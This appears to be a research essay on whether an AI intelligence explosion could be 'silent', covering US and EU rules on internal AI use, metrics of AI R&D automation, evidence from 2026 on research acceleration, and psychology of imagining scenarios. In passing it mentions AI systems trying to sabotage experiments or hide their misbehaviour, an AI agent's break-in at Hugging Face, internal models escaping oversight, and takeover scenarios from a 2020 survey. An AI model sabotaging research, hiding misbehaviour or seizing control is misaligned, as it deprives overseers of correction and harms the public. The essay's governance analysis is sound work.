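Kwon and Casper compare the main rules for leading AI models as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat internal use almost the same way. Both require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must review these assessments before using a model extensively inside the company and send state officials a confidential summary of these risks every quarter.

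The public gets much less information. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it offers the model to others. California's law was already in force when Anthropic's employees began using Mythos Preview, but the public learned about the model from a badly configured website.

The two states differ in ways that affect how quickly officials would hear about trouble. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York also requires large developers to register, which California does not. California protects employees who work on such risks and report their concerns, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent. The Paypers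 reported in November 2026 that New York's law would not take effect until 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act can apply when a company puts a system into service for its own use. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models would not qualify. The Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the Act, asks companies that sign it to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. They must also report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. But a company must give regulators a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when it places that model on the market. For purely internal systems, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

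Kwon and Casper find that an internal system could escape oversight under all of these rules. Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use, so a company can largely decide for itself when an experiment has become something it must assess. The rules also rely largely on companies to judge which changes are important. An internal model might pass an assessment in January and then get more training and new tools every day in February. The company could consider each change too small to report, even if together they made the model much more capable.

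Checking what companies report is even harder. California and New York require summaries of risk assessments but not the underlying test data, and neither state's law gives officials an independent way to verify the summaries. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and the model itself. But officials would first need to know which company to ask, and they would have no reason to make that demand for a system that never leaves its developer.

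Quarterly summaries would also arrive too slowly. In the last three months of the worked example, software becomes about 14 times better, and progress speeds up from about four times today's pace to eleven times. An official who relied on a three-month-old summary would badly underestimate how capable the company's AI had become.

Stix and colleagues were more hopeful in April 2025. They examined more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. A broad reading might help a regulator that already suspected a company had a hidden system, but it would not reveal that system in the first place. The later state laws made the broad reading less useful, because they define deployment as giving a third party access and deal with internal use separately.

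### What outsiders could measure

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. They think outside organisations could begin with two of them, using public sources. One is the number of researchers each company employs, which might fall as AI replaces them. The other is how each company divides its computing power. An automated laboratory would probably use more of it to run AI workers.

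A company's staffing and chip count are both ambiguous signs of an intelligence explosion. The company might dismiss researchers because it was short of money, or keep hiring while AI did most of the research. Outsiders can estimate how many chips it has much more easily than they can find out what the chips are used for.

Companies could report more revealing information, such as computing's share of their research spending. A rise from 80 to 95 per cent would suggest that machines were replacing people, unless chips had become more expensive or the company had started larger training runs. Companies could also report which actions AI systems may take without human approval. They could record how their researchers divide their time, how often AI-generated work contains errors, and how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide their own misbehaviour.

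The most direct sign of an explosion would be faster gains in compute efficiency, measured by how much computation a developer needs to reach a fixed score on a test. If that amount went from halving every 4.5 months to halving every two months and then every month, progress would clearly be accelerating. Outsiders can track this for models on sale, but for a model used only inside the company they would need the company's own figures, which might be the first evidence of anything unusual.

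*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. The most promising metrics to report are how companies divide their computing power, how much they spend on it relative to staff, how far they rely on AI for high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert research. Industry-wide totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a single company's acceleration, which is the case that matters most here.

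Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, go further in their September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions. They argue that existing rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI for internal research or do not specify what companies must measure. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to give officials and independent auditors standard reports on the share of research contributions that AI produces, how quickly algorithms are improving, and how they split research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Economists could use these figures to improve their estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Current estimates are too imprecise to show whether progress would accelerate.

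They also propose that governments consider having independent experts test AI systems before companies use them internally, or placing auditors inside some companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. An on-site auditor with access to the research records could notice an acceleration within days, without waiting for the next quarterly summary. The auditors would need to understand the research, and the company would need to trust them with its most valuable secrets.

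Stix and colleagues had earlier suggested that companies write a system card before they begin using a model internally and share it with selected employees and government agencies. In return, a government might offer access to energy and help with security. Under that proposal, some officials would have received a description of Mythos Preview before 24 February, which was six weeks before the card was published.

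Even with better information, governments would have to decide when to act. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish some figures on how much of their research is done by AI, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

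## Which path the evidence to December 2026 fits

Society in the years before AGI should look different on each of the three paths. Most of the expectations in this table come from Forethought's descriptions of the paths, and the rest are inferences from them.

| Before AGI | Silent path | Turbocharged economy | Epistemics first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed in AI laboratories | Rises sharply while other work changes little | Rises along with research in many fields | May rise slowly |
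| Output and productivity | Close to earlier trends | Clearly faster growth in many sectors | Close to earlier trends at first |
| Jobs | Ordinary turnover | Many workers lose their jobs | May look ordinary |
| Public attention | High or low | AI is a leading political issue | People argue over which AI systems to trust |
| AI's role in decisions | People decide much as they did in 2025 | AI agents act for firms, and people learn to manage them | Institutions rely on AI for forecasts and judgement |

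Slow growth and ordinary employment are weak evidence by themselves, since all three paths could start that way. An AI industry that speeds up while everyone else carries on as before would be much better evidence for the silent path. Public attention is the weakest test, because newspapers can cover AI every day even when it has hardly changed society.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic found that Claude's share of its new code had passed 80 per cent by May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

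METR (2026) suggests some reasons in a July note. AI may need more than twice as many lines of code as a person to do the same thing. Engineers may also be writing low-stakes code 20 times faster, code that nobody would have bothered to write before and that is worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code. At 5 per cent, 20 times as much code is worth no more than the usual amount. Some researchers may also produce code that contributes nothing, because they enjoy making it with AI.

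Anthropic's employees gave a lower figure than the code count. In March, the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported even smaller gains. Their median estimates were that AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

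A controlled experiment would be more reliable than a survey, but such experiments have become hard to run. METR had been timing software developers with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that the results of its new experiment were unreliable, mainly because many more developers were unwilling to work without AI and refused to take part. Those whom AI helps most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would have underestimated the gain from AI.

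The most informative figure is the share of whole pieces of work that AI finishes. According to Chan and colleagues, AI autonomously completed, with only high-level human supervision, 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this kind of measure alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

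The gap between 26 per cent and the 80 per cent for code shows how much of the job lies outside writing code. The rise was very fast, but many curves fit two data points. An S-shaped curve through them would reach 90 per cent in January 2027. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolated Anthropic's data more cautiously. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

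Claude is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to do next. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

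OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running, so a night spent on a failed experiment counts as much as a night spent on a successful one. Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) therefore overstates the figure by describing it as three days of research output.

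OpenAI's staff still steer its agents a good deal. Someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company also had many more chips to run them on. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under direction, and it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

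### Progress at twice the old pace

All of these figures measure effort or activity. A small METR team tried to measure the result, spending 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team saw internal test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the team's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change.

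Anthropic's public estimates had been rising towards that figure. In April, it put the overall gain from AI at "well short of" a doubling. In August, it said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated this with less certainty in the private version of the August document, where its central estimate was just below two. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

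The estimate is very uncertain. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica, the estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that its team found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence to avoid helping competitors.

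"Twice as fast" also applies mainly to work with clear answers. Epoch AI, using public results, found that AI progress had accelerated on three of four measures, and those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Progress had not accelerated on the fourth, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Companies have not concentrated on training for those conditions.

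METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. This estimate can be used to check some earlier guesses about how much researchers' productivity speeds up progress. In its July note, METR guessed that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that doubling would take a fivefold speedup of researchers' work, and Anthropic thought it would take about ten times the gain it had observed, or roughly fortyfold.

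If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' productivity, the fourfold gain that employees reported would make progress 2.2 times as fast by METR's guess, 1.8 times by Redwood's and 1.3 times by Anthropic's. METR's later estimate is closer to its own guess and Redwood's than to Anthropic's. This may be partly luck, since the employees answered in March about an earlier model, but it suggests that Anthropic underestimated how much its own tools would speed up progress.

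This is still a long way from an explosion. At twice the old pace, a year's progress takes six months, whereas in the earlier worked example it eventually takes about five weeks. Nobody has yet seen self-sustaining acceleration, which would continue without more researchers or chips. Chan and colleagues judged in September that the gains from AI had not reached the threshold for this, though newer systems were probably getting close. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

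People who say that recursive self-improvement has already begun may not disagree with any of this. Two METR researchers point out that some writers use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that works without human help. Only the loosest of these definitions clearly fits 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic uses a strict one. In May he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

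### Work and output in the rest of the economy

Outside the laboratories, AI use is common but mostly shallow. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune (December 2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Gallup (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

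Companies have not seen much more profit from AI either. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. This figure could understate how much has changed inside companies, because a firm that is still reorganising may not have profited yet. But if AI were already driving the economy, more companies would probably report an effect.

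Software is the clear exception. GitHub, the platform that hosts much of the world's code, received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026, it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Commits measure value no better than lines of code do, but a fourteenfold rise means the change in how programmers work has spread far beyond a few AI companies.

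Scientists report a more modest gain. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do about a fifth more work. Nearly half used AI every day. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25 per cent said it had shrunk, so many were getting ideas faster than they could test them.

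The turbocharged economy implies that research in every field is speeding up together, so the gap between AI research and other science should be small. But a fifth more work is much less than a doubled pace. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one comes from scientists' impressions and the other from test scores, though the difference is in the direction the silent path predicts.

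Employment and productivity have changed even less. Noah Smith, in his newsletter Noahpinion, found no significant disruption to US employment in 2026 and noted that people were staying in their jobs longer. He described productivity growth as fairly robust but "nothing really amazing". There were slightly more long-distance truck drivers than ten years earlier, although drivers were once expected to be among the first workers AI would replace.

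National productivity figures would be slow to show a change of this size. If the 16 per cent of employees who use AI daily each became 20 per cent more productive and nobody else changed, output per worker would rise by about 3 per cent. Spread over three years, that would add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, which has averaged about 1.9 per cent for decades and varies a good deal from year to year. The figures rule out a boom, but they could easily hide a moderate effect from AI.

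### What was impossible to miss

Mathematics changed more than any other academic field. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong writer counted 32 of the 100 most discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 through 2025.

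Early-career mathematicians noticed AI's effect on their profession at once. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (October 2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs. About 70 per cent said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. But mathematics is a tiny profession, and proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can check every step.

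The Hugging Face break-in was the clearest sign that AI agents could cause trouble outside the company running them. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security. In August it put further restrictions on its Astra model, and the number of chips assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59 per cent the following week. Researchers quickly moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. On 16 November, California sued the company over the attack (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, November 2026).

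AI also moved the stock market. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5 per cent, as The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off, according to Reuters (November 2026) in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*. They also thought the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow the building of data centres. Investment in AI had therefore become large enough to affect pensions, even though the profits from using AI were still in doubt.

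In July, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press (September 2026). Three weeks later, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner (October 2026) reported. By early November, he did not object to guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters (November 2026) in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

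Leaders of AI companies were themselves asking for rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he hoped companies would voluntarily slow down until they had agreed on shared safety standards. AP (2026) reported even METR's fairly technical finding about Anthropic to a national audience on the day it came out.

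An intelligence explosion that began in 2027 would therefore not surprise the public. It could still be silent, because much of the politics of 2026 concerned what AI might do later. A country can argue about a future technology for years without preparing for it, and society can look the same as before when the technology arrives.

### Has the world remained much the same?

Smith thinks that AGI has already arrived, but he writes that "the world remains much the same". His observation still largely holds, because the breakthroughs since his essay, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, have not changed how most people earn a living. He overstates how far AI has spread when he writes that most people use it every day. Gallup puts daily use at work at 16 per cent, though some people use AI only at home.

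Why society has stayed calm matters more to the silent path than the calm itself. Smith quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other frictions for it. If Teslo is right, AI that could change a great deal already exists, and a fast enough self-improvement loop could reach superintelligence while institutions were still adapting.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, suspects that intelligence has diminishing returns. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes only a marginal difference beyond a certain point. He thinks clever people with good tools may already be fairly close to that point. If so, the world has stayed the same because better AI is less useful than its developers hope. A loop of self-improving AI might then run very fast without producing anything far beyond human ability, and the silent path would end without a superintelligence.

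The year's evidence partly supports each of them. AI has gone far beyond human ability in some mathematics, which is hard to explain if people were already near the limit there. But the advances are concentrated in fields where a computer can check the answer, and Chollet could still be right about politics, business and other fields where the outcome depends on facts nobody has collected yet.

Smith does not expect the calm to last, partly because much of the knowledge in firms has never been written down. The German company Zeiss makes extremely smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines using many small tricks, each known to different employees, and even the company could not explain the whole process. Smith thinks that if AI could watch people work through cameras and sensors, it could learn such tricks quickly and help weaker firms catch up with the best. That would speed up factories, where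 AI has so far changed very little, and push the economy onto the turbocharged path.

### The best fit so far

The evidence on research and the economy fits the silent path better than either alternative, but the evidence on politics does not. AI research has sped up, apparently more than other science has. Jobs, output and profits look much as they did in 2025. If superintelligence had arrived in December 2026, most people would have called the explosion silent despite the headlines.

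The turbocharged economy describes a few fields well. Programmers already manage several agents at once and worry about what happens when one goes wrong. AI finds weaknesses in computer networks faster than defenders can fix them. Young mathematicians are reconsidering their careers. AI is also a much bigger political issue than it was in 2025, as Forethought expects on that path. If other fields follow, the turbocharged economy began in 2026 but was still too small to show up in national figures.

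There are fewer signs of the epistemics-first path, but one is striking. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Nobody could have read it all in that time, so mathematicians accepted the answer to their most famous question because they trusted the checking software.

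AI's growing role in elections is less reassuring. Nieman Lab (November 2026) reported that campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. But voters, judges, ministers and people at AI companies still seem to make their own decisions. At OpenAI, for example, people still choose which ideas to pursue and whether to release a model.

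This evidence describes society before an explosion, and society may look quite different by the time one begins. If Todd is right that AI could be doing nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, and the next stage takes one and a half to two and a half years, as in the earlier calculation, AI far beyond today's would arrive about three years from now. By then, the share of employees who use AI daily would have risen from 16 per cent to about 42 per cent on the slower of the earlier model's two adoption curves, or to about 94 per cent on the faster one.

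Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up emails every morning counts as a daily user, so even a high share of daily users would not prove that society had changed. But 42 per cent would be hard to call "modest" if those users were handing over whole projects, as researchers at Anthropic do. The explosion could be silent on this timetable only if most use stayed as shallow as it is now.

### What would change this judgement

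The case for the silent path would be much stronger if another assessment like METR's found research going four or five times as fast as before, while the Census Bureau's figure of a quarter of businesses and McKinsey's figure of 37 per cent had hardly changed. It would be stronger still if the company had added few researchers or chips in the meantime, since the loop would then be close to sustaining itself.

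If AI took over most of the work but the pace stayed at about twice the old one for two years, some bottleneck would be limiting progress, and society would have far longer to adapt. It would also have far longer if the doubling reflected only one company's unusually good year, which the lower estimate of 1.4 does not rule out.

The best early sign of the turbocharged economy would probably be higher profits, because a firm's accounts can improve before national productivity does. A rise in McKinsey's figure from 37 to 60 per cent within a year would be hard to explain otherwise. Large and lasting job losses in occupations that use AI heavily would also be hard to explain otherwise, provided that other occupations were not losing jobs at the same time. US productivity growth of 4 per cent a year, sustained for several years, would be about twice the usual rate and would nearly settle the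 question, but most workers would already know about the change by then.

The main sign of the epistemics-first path would be people deferring to AI when the two disagree. A finance ministry that publishes an AI forecast next to its own has changed very little, but if it drops its own forecast whenever the two conflict, it has handed over part of its judgement. Its budget and staffing would not show this change.

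Some of the best evidence on research speed may soon come from the companies. In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits based on such measures, and that they don't cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If the loss curve suddenly steepened, outsiders could see this early warning. But pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so an acceleration that began there would not appear in the curve.

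## Why the path is easy to picture, and whether that draws attention to it

Forethought worries that the silent path gets too much attention because it is "in many ways easier to visualize" than a world that AI has already changed radically by the time AGI arrives. The comparison is between the two worlds just before AGI, and Forethought does not say that superintelligence itself is easy to imagine. It also does not measure how much attention each path gets.

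### Carrying the present forward

An author writing about a silent explosion can assume that today's governments, companies and habits will still be in place when superintelligence arrives. Parliaments still pass budgets, newspapers still break stories and most people still go to the same jobs.

Picturing the turbocharged economy takes far more invention. The author has to decide whether the workers who lost their jobs found new ones, who owns the companies that replaced them, and which parties gained from the anger. The author also has to decide how common robots are, whether courts enforce contracts between software agents, and whether China has changed in the same way. These answers depend on one another. For example, a government that taxes AI companies heavily will have different voters and enemies from one those companies helped elect.

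Suppose an author has to answer six questions like these, and each best guess has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the answers are independent, the chance that all six are right is less than 5 per cent. An author who knows this may well give up and write about a world like today's.

Picturing an unchanged world takes the same six guesses, even if they go unnoticed, because it assumes that each of these things has stayed as it was. If each has a 90 per cent chance of staying unchanged in a given year, the chance that all six do is 53 per cent over one year and about 0.2 per cent over ten. An unchanged world is therefore a reasonable forecast if the explosion comes next year, but a very poor one if it comes in the mid-2030s.

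### The part that nobody can picture

The explosion itself is much harder to imagine, because it would consist mostly of software improving inside data centres, where outsiders would see little. What comes afterwards is even harder to imagine, as writers on the subject have admitted for decades.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) described the arrival of superhuman intelligence as a point where we must discard our existing models of the world. He thought science fiction writers had noticed the problem early because their job is to work out in detail what technology might do. They had once been able to set their strangest inventions millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and it was getting closer.

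Vinge thought the event that set off the change might surprise even the people who caused it. He imagined a researcher protesting that all the earlier models had been catatonic and that the team had only been adjusting some parameters. But he expected society to change noticeably in the years before that event. He predicted that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until true technological unemployment arrived, and that radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster.

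People who build AI now also say they cannot picture what would follow rapid self-improvement. One researcher at a leading AI company, whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, compared it to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes. The researcher could not see what it would be like to have built something that improved itself so quickly. Anthropic writes of a world with full recursive self-improvement, "We do not have good intuitions for what this world would look like". It explains that people, and tools that people built, have always driven the economy, so nobody knows how an economy would work once human labour is no longer competitive.

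Some people deal with the wall by assuming that the present continues beyond it. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises animal advocates who discuss how transformative AI will affect factory farming as if factory farming would still exist. It argues that either AI progress slows down or the future becomes radically strange, with digital minds and self-copying space probes. That may be too confident, but the habit it describes is real, since it is easier to imagine a familiar industry with better machines than a world in which the industry makes no sense.

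### Experiments on imagining

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether things that come easily to mind also seem more common or more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this tendency in *Availability* (1973). In one of their experiments, people heard a list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who then judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

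Another experiment in *Availability* is closer to writing scenarios, because people had to construct examples in their heads. Tversky and Kahneman asked how many different committees one could form from ten people. The median answer was about 70 for committees of two and about 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer is 45 for both, since every choice of two people leaves out a group of eight, but pairs are much easier to think of. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people judge complicated events in a similar way, considering only the simplest scenarios that occur to them.

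The result with famous names has held up in later work, including several experiments by Stuart McKelvie. The same paper's result about letters has held up less well. Tversky and Kahneman found that people think letters such as K are more common at the start of English words than in third place, although the opposite is true. Their explanation was that it is much easier to think of words by their first letter. In 1998, Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters and found that ease of recall did not predict people's answers.

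Added detail can also make a story seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. An invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension alone. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the longer story, in which the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break, and 0.14 per cent for the shorter one.

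The best-known experiment in that paper asked about Linda, a fictional woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Of 142 students, 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Many later studies have found the same error. Klaus Fiedler found in 1988 that the error is much rarer when people are asked how many of 100 such women fit each description. In later joint work by Kahneman and one of his critics, this wording did not always remove the error.

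This should make readers wary of any detailed account of the future, whichever path it describes. A story in which a named company builds a named system in a particular month is easier to believe than the bare statement that AI progress might accelerate, but less likely to be true.

John Carroll tested imagination more directly in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, he had some people imagine Gerald Ford winning and others imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it as more likely than the others did. Carroll got a similar result when people imagined a good or bad season for a university football team. The participants had learned nothing new about the candidates or the team.

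The experiment most relevant to Forethought's worry is about disease. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini, Donna Schwartzman and Kim Reynolds told students that an illness was spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that are easy to imagine, such as headaches, aching muscles and low energy. Others read about symptoms that are hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver, a malfunctioning nervous system and a vague sense of disorientation. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Trying to imagine the hard symptoms had the opposite effect.

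Neither Carroll's experiments nor the disease study seems to have had a large direct replication with a plan published in advance, which is now the usual standard for results of this kind. Their main support comes from related experiments. In a 1982 study in an Arizona city by Larry Gregory, Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, about 47 per cent of residents who had imagined themselves using cable television later subscribed, compared with about 20 per cent of those who had only heard about its benefits.

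### From students to planners

The disease study does not clearly predict that people will overrate the silent path, because only part of the path is easy to imagine. The years before the explosion are like the headaches, easy to imagine in detail, but superintelligence is more like the inflamed liver. People who try and fail to imagine it may conclude that it is unlikely and pay the silent path too little attention. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether a person already accepts that superintelligence is possible. Those who do mainly have to imagine the world in which it arrives, and a world that AI has not visibly changed is the easiest to imagine. For everyone else, the difficulty of imagining superintelligence may have the stronger effect.

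Expertise does not fully protect against this. The analysts of 1982 were professional forecasters. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reports that specialists who worked through detailed scenarios for Canada's future then gave them probabilities that added up to well over 100 per cent. But these experts were answering a researcher's questions, whereas people such as Byrnes and Christiano have defended their views for years against knowledgeable critics. Such arguments ought to expose some of the assumptions that an easy picture hides, though none of the experiments tested whether they do.

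The experiments also provide little evidence about how people divide their effort. The cable television study found a change in behaviour, but the residents were considering one cheap purchase. A foundation that divides its budget among several possible futures has to compare them, and it may care about the size of a danger as much as its probability. Exaggerating the probability of one future could lead the foundation to spend too much on it, or could make no difference if the foundation funds whatever work it can find good people to do.

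### What planners worry about

Forethought has in mind the people who plan for advanced AI. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed that group in August 2020 for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They wrote to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause.

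In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable enough to take over. Two more scenarios came from Christiano. In one, society gradually hands its decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, and in the other, AI systems that seek influence eventually take control. The last two were war and misuse. On average, war and misuse together received 26 per cent and "other scenarios" 25 per cent, which left about half for the three kinds of AI takeover. "Superintelligence" therefore received less than half of the total, and an equal split among the three would have given it only about 16 per cent.

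These answers suggest that the field was not fixated on one fast scenario even in 2020. But they measure belief rather than attention, and a researcher might give "Superintelligence" 16 per cent while working on it every day. The scenario also did not specify how much AI had changed society before the takeover, so it could belong to any of Forethought's three paths. The LessWrong edition of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* warns that the scenarios overlapped and that readers should treat the results only as a rough guide.

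Newer surveys also find a wide range of worries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The five harms they expected to be most severe in the next five years came from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Centralised power is a main danger of the turbocharged economy, and false information is one way the epistemics-first path could go badly, so these experts had not overlooked worlds that AI changes early.

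The leaders of the AI safety community might still be more single-minded than AI experts in general. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled 59 people in February 2026 who were about to attend a summit on existential security. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Society could change a lot in seven years, so a typical attendee who planned for an unchanged world would need a reason to expect slow adoption. Attendees also heavily upvoted memos that called for more emphasis on the risks of AI that does what its owners want, such as a small group seizing power. One reader pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, so the survey probably understates the range of opinion.

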